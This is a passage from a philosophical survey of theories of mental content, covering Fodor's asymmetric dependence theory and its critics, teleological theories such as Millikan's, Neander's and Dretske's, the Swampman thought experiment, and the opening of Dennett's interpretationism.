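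Fodor accepts that mistakes can be lawful. If foxes at dusk regularly cause "X"s, then it is a law that they do. Cummins's point that some errors are perfectly regular is therefore no objection, since the theory distinguishes the dog law from the fox law by which one depends on the other, not by how reliable they are.

### Breaking a law

The fox law depends on the dog law if the dog law is part of what makes the fox law hold. Fodor regards this relation as basic and doesn't think it needs an analysis. In practice, though, he usually tests for it by asking what would happen if one of the laws failed. For "X" to mean dog, one of these conditionals has to be true and the other false:

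- If dogs did not cause "X"s, foxes would not cause "X"s either. (True)
- If foxes did not cause "X"s, dogs would not cause "X"s either. (False)

Philosophers commonly evaluate such conditionals by considering possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been. "If I had struck the match, it would have lit" is true if the match lights in the worlds most like ours in which I strike it. Boghossian quotes a formulation of Fodor's theory in these terms, which says that there must be a world in which Xs cause "X"s and nothing else does, and that this world must be more like ours than any world in which something else causes "X"s and Xs do not. Fodor can't require that no worlds of the second kind exist, since "X" might have meant fox.

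Boghossian argues that Fodor has brought back something he criticised in his rivals' theories, a special situation in which only the right thing causes the symbol. Fodor replies that his rivals need this situation to be possible under the actual laws. The worlds he compares all violate the actual law that foxes cause "X"s. Boghossian grants the difference but doesn't think it affects his main objections.

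Pavlov's experiments illustrate why the theory makes the dependence synchronic. A dog salivates at food, and after hearing a bell with its meals it also salivates at the bell. The bell has this effect only because food already had it, not the other way round. If dependence on the past counted, salivation would therefore satisfy the asymmetric-dependence condition for meaning food. But once the dog has learned the association, the bell has its own connection to salivation. If the connection between food and salivation were then broken, the bell would presumably still work for a while, so the bell law doesn't depend synchronically on the food law.

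The origin of a causal law can also suggest the wrong content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who comes to apply "X" to dogs only by observing foxes. The law connecting dogs to "X" would then originate from the law connecting foxes to "X", but that is no reason to think that her "X" means fox.

### Testing dog, fox and dog-or-fox

To apply the theory to the woman who mistakes a fox for a dog, we can compare her actual situation with three others.

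| Situation | Do dogs cause "X"s? | Do foxes cause "X"s? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual: she can't tell foxes from dogs at dusk | Yes | Yes |
| A: she can tell them apart | Yes | No |
| B: the look of a dog no longer causes "X"s in her | No | No |
| C: she can tell them apart, and "X" now responds to foxes | No | Yes |

Suppose the dog law fails, as it does in B and C. We can reach B just by disconnecting "X" from the look of a dog, while reaching C requires both improving her powers of discrimination and attaching "X" to foxes. B is therefore nearer to the actual situation if we count changes, as Fodor did in 1991 when he discussed water and its look-alike XYZ. Since foxes do not cause "X"s in B, the fox law depends on the dog law.

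Now suppose the fox law fails, as it does in A and B. In A she has become better at recognising foxes but responds to dogs as before. In B she no longer responds to dogs either. A is therefore nearer to the actual world, and dogs still cause "X"s there, so the dog law doesn't depend on the fox law. Since the fox law does depend on the dog law, "X" has the content dog; to have the content fox, it would need the dependence to run the other way.

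"X" does not mean dog or fox either. If it did, the dog law would depend on the law that dogs or foxes cause "X"s. Let us say that this disjunctive law fails if either animal stops causing "X"s. It then fails in A, where dogs still cause "X"s but foxes no longer do, so the dog law can hold without it. But if the dog law fails, the disjunctive law fails too. The disjunctive law therefore depends on the dog law, and not the other way round. So "X" means dog, and the woman's thought about the fox is false.

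How often each animal causes an "X" doesn't affect this result. Even if foxes caused ninety-five of her next hundred "X"s and dogs only five, A would still be nearer than C. This is an advantage over theories that match symbols with whatever they correlate with best. The theory also seems to correctly handle the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which causes an "X" only because dogs do.

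However, every change listed in the table is a change in the woman, and Fodor's conditions allow a law to fail in other ways.

### Sufficient conditions

Fodor claims only that his conditions are sufficient for content. He leaves open that some or even all of our actual thoughts get their contents in another way. The theory needs to allow this for logical symbols, and probably for words that people introduce by definition. Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, imagines the word "superbillionaire", which means a person with at least a hundred billion dollars. In his example, half a dozen such people exist, but they hide how rich they are, and neither they nor anyone close to them uses the word. So no superbillionaire ever causes anyone to say the word, yet it refers to them.

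Fodor could reply that his theory isn't meant for words with definitions. Putnam objects that we would have to interpret a language before we could tell which of its words have definitions, and so before we could apply the theory. This objection would be serious if the theory were a method for interpreting languages, but it is weaker if Fodor only wants to say what makes a symbol mean what it does, since a word can have a definition whether or not we can tell.

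Fodor also drew a more ambitious conclusion from claiming only that his conditions are sufficient. He held that critics miss the point when they show that the dependences don't hold in actual people, because "I get to stipulate the counterfactuals". Greenberg rightly rejects this. If the woman's "X" means dog but satisfies Fodor's conditions for meaning something else, the conditions aren't sufficient. Fodor therefore has to consider actual thinkers, at least to make sure that the theory doesn't assign the wrong contents to their thoughts.

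Stipulation also makes the problem of error too easy to solve. Suppose someone proposes that a property Z determines which law fixes content, then stipulates that the dog law has Z and the fox law lacks it. Her theory would allow for error whatever Z was. To solve the disjunction problem, she would have to find a plausible property that distinguishes these laws in people who actually make mistakes.

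Adams and Aizawa argued that Fodor's conditions wrongly admit some cases and wrongly exclude others. Ted Warfield defended the theory by reinterpreting one condition and adding a new one. Adams and Aizawa replied that they had suggested these repairs themselves, and that neither saves the theory. Adding a condition could fix only the first problem, since it can't admit any cases that the theory already excludes. The wrongly excluded cases matter less if the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. But if most human thoughts were excluded, the theory would explain little about how people come to have beliefs.

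Some objections to the theory, such as the one about microelectrodes, depend on how we sort tokens into types, but the following objections arise however we sort them.

### Sensory projections

Suppose, unrealistically, that dogs have only one route to "X", through a single retinal pattern P:

dog → P → "X"

If P stopped causing "X"s, dogs would stop causing them too. But if dogs stopped causing "X"s because their appearance had changed, P would still cause an "X" whenever something else produced P. So the dog law depends asymmetrically on the P law, and by Fodor's test "X" means P.

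Real dogs produce many patterns, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. If one pattern stopped causing "X"s, dogs could still cause "X"s through the others, so the dog law doesn't depend on the law for any single pattern. But the dog law may still depend on the law for all of them together, which suggests that "X" means P₁ or P₂ or P₃ and so on. Fodor replies that we could never complete this list. A person with the right background beliefs can recognise a cow from the faintest smell or glimpse, so almost any pattern could lead someone to think of a cow. He holds that a primitive symbol can't have such an open-ended disjunction as its content.

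Boghossian has doubts about this reply but accepts it for the sake of argument, so he takes the theory's only candidates for a symbol's meaning to be distal causes. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, challenge both of Fodor's reasons for denying that symbols mean proximal stimulations.

Even if the reply works, it only excludes a rival content and doesn't show that "X" means dog. The asymmetric-dependence condition applies to everything that causes "X"s, including each retinal pattern. If dogs came to look different, P₁ would still cause "X"s, so the P₁ law doesn't depend on the dog law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in such a case there may be no law on which all the others depend, and the theory would then give "X" no content.

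A defender could exempt proximal causes from the condition, as Boghossian's reading in effect does. She could not justify this by saying that "X" isn't about proximal causes, since the theory has to explain why it isn't. She could exempt them because they occur at the surface of the body, but some symbols represent events there, such as the pressure of a ring on a finger.

Fodor's appeal to background beliefs also creates a problem. Someone who sees a currawong, an Australian bird, but believes that there are no currawongs in Australia may conclude that it is a magpie. With suitable beliefs, almost anything can cause a magpie thought. Boghossian argues that we could therefore never recognise a situation in which only magpies cause such thoughts. The situation could exist even if Fodor can't identify it, but unless we have some way of recognising it, we have little reason to believe that his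 theory assigns the right content.

### Kinds that nobody can tell apart

Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people once could not tell them apart and called both jade. Suppose that both minerals caused "X"s in a jade carver of that time. If either had stopped causing "X"s in him, the other would have stopped too, because he responded to both in the same way. The dependence is symmetric, so "X" means neither jadeite nor nephrite.

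The carver's symbol "X" doesn't mean jade either, if jade is whatever is jadeite or nephrite. If jade stopped causing "X"s, each mineral would stop causing them too. But if either mineral stopped causing "X"s, so would the other, and then jade would no longer cause them. Because the dependence runs both ways, the theory gives the symbol no content, although the carver surely had thoughts about jade.

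Boghossian describes a case in which the theory gives a symbol too much content. A hypothetical substance, ABC, differs from water in its chemistry but behaves differently only in gravity as strong as that inside a black hole, where no human could survive long enough to measure the difference. ABC is plentiful on Pluto, and anyone who came across it would take it for water. In every situation that people could reach, whatever allows water to cause the water symbol also allows ABC to cause it. A purely law-based theory therefore implies that the symbol refers to both substances, but our word "water" seems to refer only to H₂O.

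Fodor responded to cases of this kind with the actual-history condition. ABC on Pluto has never caused anyone to think of water, so the condition excludes it from what the symbol means. Boghossian objects that no unicorn has ever caused a thought, so the condition would require the unicorn symbol to be a compound of other symbols. A theory that relies only on laws might avoid this, because a law could link unicorns to the symbol even if there are no unicorns. Lynne Rudder Baker doubts, however, that such a law could distinguish unicorns from horned zebras that look just like them. Boghossian also thinks that the condition fails if our lakes contain traces of ABC, because the traces would occasionally cause thoughts of water, but ABC would still be an impurity, like iron pyrites in a sample of gold.

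Fodor also answered the case of XYZ by appealing to speakers' intention to use "water" only for stuff of the same kind as their local samples. If they could tell XYZ from H₂O, they would keep applying the word to H₂O and stop applying it to XYZ. The XYZ law therefore depends on the H₂O law and not the other way round. Perhaps Fodor could extend this answer to ABC, since the worlds he compares already break actual laws, and one of them might contain people who can detect the difference. But the answer doesn't settle the case of jade, because the carver's local samples include both minerals.

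By 1994 Fodor had a simpler answer, which Brook and Stainton (1997) discuss in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*. He said Twin Earth cases don't occur in our world and won't occur in any world with laws much like ours. He may be right about XYZ, but jadeite and nephrite are both real. Fodor can still say that the carver's symbol gets its content in some other way, but he would then need to explain why a causal theory doesn't cover a symbol for an ordinary kind of stone when stones of that kind regularly cause it.

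### The charge of circularity

William Seager, like Adams and Aizawa, objects that Fodor needs to explain why foxes can cause a pattern of neural firing only because dogs can, since many things might cause such a pattern independently. The obvious explanation is that "X" means dog and the woman mistakes the fox for a dog. But that explanation would be circular, because Fodor uses the dependence to explain meaning.

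It is less convincing for look-alikes. A fox at dusk produces much the same retinal pattern as a dog, and we can describe this resemblance without saying what "X" means. But this explanation appeals to how both animals affect the retina, which suggests that the dog law and the fox law both depend on a law about appearances. Fodor then faces the problem of sensory projections again.

Fodor's own explanation begins with public language. As Greenberg reports, he thinks that some of our linguistic practices depend on others, and that the practice of applying words to things is the most basic. We can use the word "horse" to ask where the horses are only because we also apply it to horses. Speakers' intentions and policies maintain these dependences. Fodor then suggests that the dependences themselves may constitute content, whatever maintains them. He states his conditions only in terms of laws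 and their relations, so the theory wouldn't be circular even if intentions maintained the dependences among words.

This is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't explain how the dependences arise in thought. An intention to use "horse" for horses already has a content, which the theory also has to explain. We also don't have policies about when to produce a particular mental symbol, since, as Greenberg notes, mental symbols are not under our intentional control. Something else must maintain the dependences among the causes of "X", and the comparison with public language doesn't indicate what.

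Greenberg also suggests why Fodor's view can seem more obvious than it is. Suppose thoughts of Van Gogh, who painted a famous night sky, often cause someone to think of stars. Everyone can agree that these thoughts cause her star symbol only because the symbol means star. Fodor needs the much more controversial claim that the thoughts cause the symbol only because stars also cause it.

Putnam's version of the charge concerns the conditionals. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to use the word "soldier". For the dependence to be asymmetric, real soldiers would have to go on causing uses of the word even if pretenders did not. But Putnam thinks that if pretenders didn't cause uses of "soldier", the most likely reason would be that the word referred to something else. Real soldiers wouldn't cause uses of it then either, so the dependence would be symmetric. Fodor could imagine a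 world in which people always detect pretenders, but that world is very different from ours. People there would also have to know who is a soldier, and Putnam thinks such knowledge presupposes the ability to refer.

Fodor can answer part of this objection with the formulation that Boghossian quotes. It compares worlds in which only soldiers cause "soldier" with worlds in which other things do and soldiers don't. Worlds in which neither soldiers nor pretenders cause it are not compared, so it doesn't matter if they are nearest. A world of perfect detectors can be very far away, provided that a world in which only pretenders cause "soldier" is even farther. The formulation doesn't answer the rest of the objection, which is that someone has to judge these distances without considering what the word means.

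Putnam also doubts that Fodor's notion of a cause is free of intentional notions. When a pressure cooker with a stuck valve explodes, we call the stuck valve the cause, rather than the absence of holes elsewhere in the vessel, although the explosion depended on both. Which factor we call the cause depends on our interests, and an interest is itself a state about something.

Fodor can't avoid the difficulty by counting every contributing factor as a cause. The past behaviour of English speakers contributes to every use of "cat", since without it "cat" would not be an English word and cats would not cause anyone to say it. But if "cat" had been a word for something else, past behaviour would still have caused its use, while cats would not have. Fodor's test would therefore imply that "cat" means the past behaviour of English speakers.

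Fodor defends his use of the ordinary notion of cause by pointing out that geologists use it too. Putnam replies that human interests then enter into geology as well. If he is right, few sciences other than fundamental physics would meet the strictest reading of the naturalistic condition. This seems a better objection to that reading than to asymmetric dependence, since Fodor could settle for explaining content in terms as respectable as those of geology.

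### Laws and their mechanisms

In his main argument, Greenberg grants that Fodor's laws hold and that intentions may help to maintain them, but argues that the laws don't depend on one another as the theory requires. This argument, which he also presents in *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight*, doesn't rely on doubts about causes or counterfactuals.

Suppose that stars cause a person's "star"s, and that slow comets, which he regularly mistakes for stars, cause them too. Fodor would say that we can break the comet law by making comets distinguishable from stars, but that we can break the star law only by changing how the person uses "star", which would break the comet law as well. Greenberg replies that we can also break the star law by changing the stars. If they were much colder or surrounded by dense dust, they would no longer look like points of light. The person has not changed, so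 he would still respond with "star" to anything that did, and comets would continue to cause "star"s while stars would not.

The same thing could happen to dogs and foxes. If all dogs suddenly looked like sheep, the woman would no longer respond to them with "X". A fox at dusk would still look the way dogs used to, so it would still cause an "X". Foxes would then cause "X"s while dogs would not, as in C, but the woman would not have changed.

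According to Greenberg, this is possible because laws such as the star law need a mechanism, part of which lies outside the thinker. Intentions alone can't connect stars with "star"s, since stars also have to affect his senses reliably. The comet law shares the part of the mechanism inside the thinker but has its own outside part. For the comet law to depend asymmetrically on the star law, the star law's whole mechanism would have to be a proper part of the comet law's mechanism. Light from the stars is no part of how comets cause "star"s, so the comet law depends only on something the star law also needs, not on the star law itself.

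Fodor might say that the dust merely interferes with the star law, which still holds when other things are equal. Greenberg accepts that some changes interfere with a mechanism while others remove part of it, and admits that he has no exact account of the difference. But there must be a difference, because if every change counted as interference, a law could hold without any mechanism, and every law would hold in every world. Since part of the mechanism is outside the thinker, some external change must be able to remove it.

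The person would probably soon learn what stars now look like and apply "star" to them again, but this later learning is irrelevant because the theory concerns synchronic dependence. Comparing the size of the changes, as Fodor did in 1991, doesn't help either. Putting dust around the stars breaks only the star law, and putting it around the comets breaks only the comet law, so there is no obvious asymmetry between the two changes.

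Fodor could respond by counting only changes in the thinker, as in the table. This would restore the asymmetry between stars and comets, though he would need a reason for the restriction that doesn't presuppose what "star" means. But it wouldn't help with causes that work by association. Suppose the person's eyesight becomes so poor that he no longer responds to points of light in the sky. Stars then stop causing "star"s in him, and only he has changed. If he associates Van Gogh directly with stars, thoughts of Van Gogh will still cause "star"s.

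Uslu reports a related point by Aytekin and Sayan. A horse can cause a "cow" token because it resembles a cow, whereas milk causes "cow" tokens by association, and that association could survive if cows stopped causing "cow" tokens. Fodor counted such associative causes among the evidence that meaning is robust, and they are the hardest cases for asymmetric dependence.

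## Teleological theories: content from selection and learning

Fodor tried to identify the cause that fixes a symbol's content by asking how causal laws depend on one another at a single time. Teleological theorists hold instead that a state means whatever it has the function of indicating, or of guiding action towards, and that it has this function because of what earlier states of its kind did.

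A thing can fail to do what it has the function of doing, so functions leave room for error. For example, the height of a mercury column in a glass tube depends on both air temperature and pressure, so people can use the same tube as a thermometer or a pressure gauge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If a change in pressure moves the column while the temperature stays the same, the thermometer gives a false reading, but a pressure gauge with its mercury at the same height may give a true one. The two devices respond to the air in the same way and differ only in function. Similarly, if "X" has the function of indicating dogs, a fox can cause an "X" without becoming part of what "X" means.

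A thermometer, however, gets its function from the people who make or use it, and the naturalistic condition rules out explaining content in terms of intentions. Teleological theorists therefore need functions that don't depend on anyone's intentions.

### Functions without designers

Hearts have the function of pumping blood, although nobody designed them. Most teleological theorists explain such functions by natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes an influential definition that Karen Neander gave in 1991. Roughly, a trait's function is to do what earlier traits of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led selection to favour the genes for it. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but this is not their function, because the noise did not help our ancestors survive or reproduce.

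A function in this sense differs from a causal role. A causal role consists of what a thing is disposed to do now, so nothing can have a role it is unable to play. But a pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because earlier pineal glands secreted it.

Neander's definition refers to traits of the same type. The damaged gland doesn't do what working pineal glands do, so something else must make it a pineal gland, presumably its descent from working ones. Teleological theorists therefore type states partly by history, so two systems with the same causal organisation today can differ in content if their pasts differ.

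Suppose a mutation gives some rabbits neurons that fire when a dog is in view and make the rabbit freeze. Dogs overlook these rabbits more often, so the rabbits leave more offspring and the neurons spread. The firing now has the function of indicating dogs, and it misrepresents if a stuffed dog or a microelectrode sets it off. It would have this function even if bushes moving in the wind caused nineteen firings in twenty. The one firing caused by a dog could still explain why the neurons spread, since freezing does a rabbit little harm and a dog can kill it. A theory on which a state represents whatever it correlates with best would imply that the neurons in this case represent moving bushes.

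### Millikan, Papineau and Neander

Ruth Millikan holds that every representation passes from a producer to a consumer. When a beaver (the producer) senses danger, it splashes its tail on the water, and nearby beavers (the consumers) dive for cover. The splash means whatever had to be true on past occasions for diving to help in the way that led selection to preserve the response. Diving helped when there was danger at the place and time of the splash, so the splash means that there is danger there and then. Inside a single animal, the producer might be its visual system and the consumer the system that controls its movements.

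David Papineau applies the same reasoning to vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. In *Teleosemantics*, he says that each call is true in the circumstance where the monkeys' response to it would help them survive.

For people, Papineau starts with desires. A desire's content is the effect for which selection or learning favoured it, and a belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. When a woman who wants juice walks to the refrigerator, she will succeed if the juice is there, so she believes that it is there. Her walk also depends on other beliefs, such as where the refrigerator is, and Papineau hopes to isolate the content of each belief by comparing the different sets of beliefs it belongs to. But her success also requires gravity and oxygen,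 and she may have no beliefs about either. True beliefs therefore don't guarantee success, and it is unclear how Papineau should amend the theory.

Neander's theory covers only perception and starts from what causes a state. The standard example is the frog, whose visual system responds to small, dark, moving things and makes its tongue dart out. On Millikan's theory, the frog's visual state means that there is frog food, because the tongue's movement helped past frogs only when it brought in food. On Neander's theory, the state means that there is something small, dark and moving. No frog's visual system has ever been able to detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured that ability.

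Both theories explain why the frog's state isn't about the pattern on its retina. Millikan can say that retinal patterns don't feed frogs. Neander says that selection favoured responding to the pattern because this was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Like Fodor's condition, hers is asymmetric, but it picks out the object, whereas his could pick out the retinal pattern. Some critics doubt that her condition is consistent with the rest of her theory.

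### Functions from learning

Fodor doubted that natural selection could shape individual mental representations, since brains are too plastic and vary too much from person to person. If it did, we would be born with ideas of cars and film stars. Millikan replies that selection gave octopuses a mechanism for changing colour, and that each pattern it produces has the function of hiding the octopus in its present surroundings, even if no octopus has been there before. Similarly, a mechanism selected for learning to recognise faces can give a new state the function of recognising one particular face.

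Dretske gave learning a larger part. In 1986 he discussed ocean bacteria with internal magnets that guide them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-free sediment where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like an error if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment. But if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, they worked correctly. Adding a second way of detecting the sediment, such as a light sensor, would not settle the matter, because the content could still be "magnetic field or dim light".

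Dretske concluded that only a creature that can keep learning new signs of the same thing has states with determinate contents, because in such a creature no fixed list of proximal causes could be what a state is about. This seems to exclude the perceptual states that animals are born with. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he appears to drop this general requirement, though he still holds that the kind of content that explains behaviour comes from learning.

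Learning doesn't require a teacher. Suppose a bird eats a bitter orange butterfly, feels sick and afterwards avoids butterflies that look like it. A harmless orange butterfly could have triggered the bird's state while it was learning, just as a fox could have triggered the learner's state during the lessons in Fodor's example. But a harmless butterfly would not have made the bird sick, so the bird would not have learned to avoid anything. The state came to control avoidance because of the bitter butterflies, without anyone intending it. This is a good reply to Fodor, but it works only where the difference between two causes affects the reward. If a child learns to approach dogs because they are friendly, and foxes would have been equally friendly, the reward would have been the same with either animal. A defender can still say that only dogs actually rewarded the child, and that a learning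 history includes only what did happen.

Fodor also objected that no principled line separates learning from having learned. Children use words correctly and incorrectly for years, and adults continue to correct themselves. This is a problem for Dretske's 1981 theory, which needs a definite end to the learning period to determine when a fox causes an error. The problem is less serious if a state's function at any time depends on which of its past effects brought success, because the function can then develop gradually. But a child's early thoughts may then have no definite content, so it may be indeterminate whether her first apparent mistakes are errors.

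Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) allows more sources of function. On his account, a system represents things if it meets two conditions. First, it reliably produces some outcome in response to different inputs and in different circumstances, and this outcome has been stabilised by natural selection, by individual learning or by helping the system itself to persist. Second, the system's internal states stand in useful relations to the world. They may correlate with features of the environment, or the relations among them may mirror relations among things outside, as in a map. By this standard, some plants and bacteria probably have representations. Tyler Burge objects to theories this generous, arguing that psychological explanations add nothing to our understanding of such simple organisms.

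### Normal conditions

Stampe suggested that a symbol's content depends on what causes it under normal conditions. Fodor replied that even if only dogs cause "X"s in good light, "X" might mean dog only in good light. We would still need a reason to think that it means the same at dusk, when foxes cause it too, because it could then mean dog or fox.

Millikan uses "Normal conditions", with a capital N, to mean the conditions that explain how a mechanism succeeded on the occasions that led selection to preserve it. The objections above seem decisive if the term means only good viewing conditions. Good light may explain why the rabbit's neurons fired, but it doesn't explain why freezing then saved the rabbit from the dog, so it isn't part of the content. The neurons also keep their function at dusk, just as the damaged gland keeps its own.

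Neander raised a different objection to Millikan's definition. Catching a fly benefited past frogs only when the fly was uninfected and no crow was nearby, because an infected fly or a crow could kill the frog. Neander argued that on Millikan's theory, the frog's state should therefore mean that there is an uninfected fly and no crow nearby. Millikan replied that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections or crows, so the visual system can't have the function of detecting their absence.

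This reply is hard to apply consistently. A small, dark, moving shape carries information about food only because most such things near frogs are food, and presumably most of them are also uninfected. If Millikan requires a closer connection than this between the frog's eye and what the state represents, she moves towards Neander's view that the frog represents only what it can see.

### The frog and the fly

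Fodor's best-known objection to selection-based theories of content concerns properties that always occur together. Suppose that in one pond all flies are small, dark, moving things, and all small, dark, moving things are flies. A frog that snaps at one snaps at the other, and the same frogs survive whichever way we describe what they snap at. Fodor concludes that we can describe the frog's mechanism as a fly detector or as a detector of small, dark, moving things. If the mechanism's content depends on which description we choose, we have not explained that content naturalistically.

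Fodor gives a later version of the argument in *Against Darwinism*. He points out that an adaptation for catching flies isn't automatically one for catching "ambient black nuisances", even if all the nuisances are flies and there are no other flies. "Selected for", like "believes that", distinguishes between descriptions of the same things. So knowing that catching flies helped frogs isn't enough to know what selection favoured the mechanism for.

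Properties that always occur together can have different effects, so a causal explanation can help distinguish them even though counting survivors can't. Flies kept frogs alive because they were nutritious, not because they were dark. *Darwin and Disjunction* adds that a state solves a problem of survival only under certain descriptions, and that foraging theory, the branch of biology that explains how animals search for food, could not generalise without those descriptions.

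Neander identified a harder problem, which remains even if the properties don't always occur together. Suppose a new form of haemoglobin lets antelopes take up more oxygen, climb higher, reach richer pasture and have more young. All of these effects help the new form spread, so all of them seem to belong to its function. Similarly, the fly's dark, moving shape caused the frog to snap, and its nutrients fed the frog. Selection depended on both, so the theorist needs a further principle to decide which one the frog's internal state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several proposals for such a principle.

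| Philosopher | What the frog's state means | Is the frog wrong to snap at a lead pellet? |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | There is frog food | Yes |
| Neander | There is something small, dark and moving | No |
| Nicholas Agar | There is small, dark, moving frog food | Yes |
| Manolo Martínez | There is something like a fly | Yes |

On Neander's account, a frog can still be wrong. For example, frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark.

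These philosophers disagree about content but not about how frogs evolved, so evolutionary history alone doesn't settle the question. Paul Pietroski tried to settle it with an imaginary species, the kimu. A mutation gives some kimu an inner state that red things cause. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the red sunrise, and this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it helps kimu avoid snorf. Millikan accepts that the state therefore means there are fewer snorf in that direction. Yet if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, these kimu would walk over to it. Neander's theory implies that they represent red, which explains this behaviour much better.

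Neander's theory is less helpful for the woman who sees a fox at dusk. If her visual state represents only how the animal looks, it may be accurate. Her mistake is her belief that the animal is a dog, which a theory of perception doesn't cover. Millikan's theory could cover this belief if the woman's "X" was useful in the past because dogs were there, and not merely because things looked like dogs.

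### What history adds

Fodor's theory gave no content to the symbol used by the carver who couldn't tell jadeite from nephrite. A teleological theorist can say that the symbol means jade, because both minerals were present when the carver learned to use it and his work with both was rewarded. XYZ isn't part of what "water" means on Earth, since it played no part in how anyone here learned to recognise water. Thoughts of Van Gogh can cause a person to think of stars without changing the content of his "star", whether or not they would still do so if stars themselves didn't cause him to think of stars.

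But thoughts that come by association, or in answer to a question, also show a limit of these theories. If the only function of "X" were to indicate that a dog is nearby, thinking "X" in answer to the question about Fido would be an error, and it isn't. The rabbit's neurons serve only as an alarm, but a person can use the same symbol to believe, wonder or deny that there is a dog. Papineau could reply that a symbol gets its content from what it contributes to beliefs and desires that have functions, and keeps that content in other thoughts. Nobody has worked out this reply in enough detail to show that it succeeds.

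Thoughts about quarks and thoughts about tomorrow are even harder cases. Quarks are everywhere, so responding to their presence rather than their absence can never have helped anyone. And tomorrow can't have caused any past success. No naturalistic theory yet explains such thoughts, but they are especially difficult for a theory that relies on past benefits.

Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's theories all have trouble allowing for states that misrepresent things in the same way every time. Our colour experiences would be an example if it turned out that nothing is really coloured. Millikan's theory allows a state to be false nearly all the time, as with the nervous rabbits, but the state must have been true on the occasions that explain its survival. If nothing has ever been red,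 there were no such occasions for experiences of red.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning destroys him beside a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. This creature, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. Davidson denied that Swampman would have thoughts, since it can't recognise friends it has never met. His argument relied on Swampman's lack of a personal past, but Swampman has no evolutionary past either. On the standard teleological theories, its states therefore have no functions, and so no contents.

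Swampman's states have the same narrow role as Davidson's and respond to dogs and refrigerators in the same way, so functional typing puts them in the same types. But the teleological theorist says that Davidson believes there is juice in the refrigerator, while Swampman, who walks there in the same way, believes nothing. Many people find this incredible. It seems even harder to accept if consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain. Swampman would then have sensations of red, and it would presumably seem to him that something was red, which is already a state with content.

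Neander and Millikan reply that our intuitions about Swampman are mistaken. People in 1700 could imagine water without H₂O, but since water is H₂O, what they imagined was impossible. Likewise, if belief is by nature a product of selection or learning, a Swampman with beliefs is impossible, however easily we can imagine one.

Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, says that Swampman is "not even the start of an objection" to the theory. He treats the theory as a scientific reduction that describes what beliefs are in the actual world, so it doesn't matter whether a merely possible creature could have beliefs without a history. Peter Schulte objects that if such a creature could have beliefs, belief can't simply be a matter of selection, and the reduction fails. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues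 that one can restate the objection using only actual organisms.

The comparison with water is the better reply, but it needs support. H₂O explains what water does, whereas Davidson's history doesn't seem necessary to explain what he does now, since Swampman does the same things without it. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) answers that sciences study "real kinds", whose members resemble one another for a reason. We can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs share ancestors and selection removes harmful mutations. Human psychology can generalise for the same reason. Swampman resembles Davidson because they have the same physical structure, and Davidson resembles other people because of their common ancestry, but neither connects Swampman with people in general. Millikan concludes that human psychology doesn't apply to him.

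This explains why human psychology works, but it doesn't show that belief must be a historical kind. If many Swampmen appeared, a psychologist who assigned them the beliefs of the people they replicated would predict their behaviour very well. Millikan could say that each prediction depended on a separate coincidence. But she would still have to explain why Swampmen whose behaviour can be predicted this way have no states that deserve to be called beliefs.

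Her other argument is more damaging to theories that rely on present dispositions. Suppose one of Swampman's states is about Davidson's wife because she would cause it. She would not cause it if she wore a good enough disguise, and a lookalike in Australia would cause it if the two met. Similarly, his rabbit state would respond to mechanical rabbits at Disneyland. To get the content we would naturally assign, we have to count some possible encounters and ignore others, and Millikan sees no principled way to do this without looking at history. Greenberg's example of colder stars raised the same difficulty for Fodor, since the result depended on which changes we allowed. If she is right, a theory that ignores history leaves both Swampman and Davidson without determinate thoughts, rather than giving Swampman the thoughts Davidson has.

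Shea's account makes the consequence less extreme. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Swampman has no settled contents when he first appears, but acquires them as he learns from feedback and his successes stabilise his behaviour. On this view, his first walk to the refrigerator involves no belief about juice, but a later one may, even if his brain works in much the same way both times. Landau and Keren suggest that artificial systems could also acquire contents through learning.

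Bence Nanay's account of function doesn't depend on history at all. He holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's states have functions from the start. But "would contribute" again raises the question of which possible circumstances count, and critics have other objections to his account.

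## Interpretationism: content from the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system believes that p if the assignment of beliefs and desires that best explains its behaviour includes the belief that p. A psychologist could predict what Swampman does by assigning him Davidson's beliefs. Davidson did much to develop interpretationism, even though he denied that Swampman would have thoughts.

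In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a way of predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional strategy. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act on them. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way, and in enough detail, is a believer in the fullest sense. He excludes the lectern in his lecture hall because treating it as a believer gives us no new predictions. If we say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we can predict that it won't move, but we already knew that.

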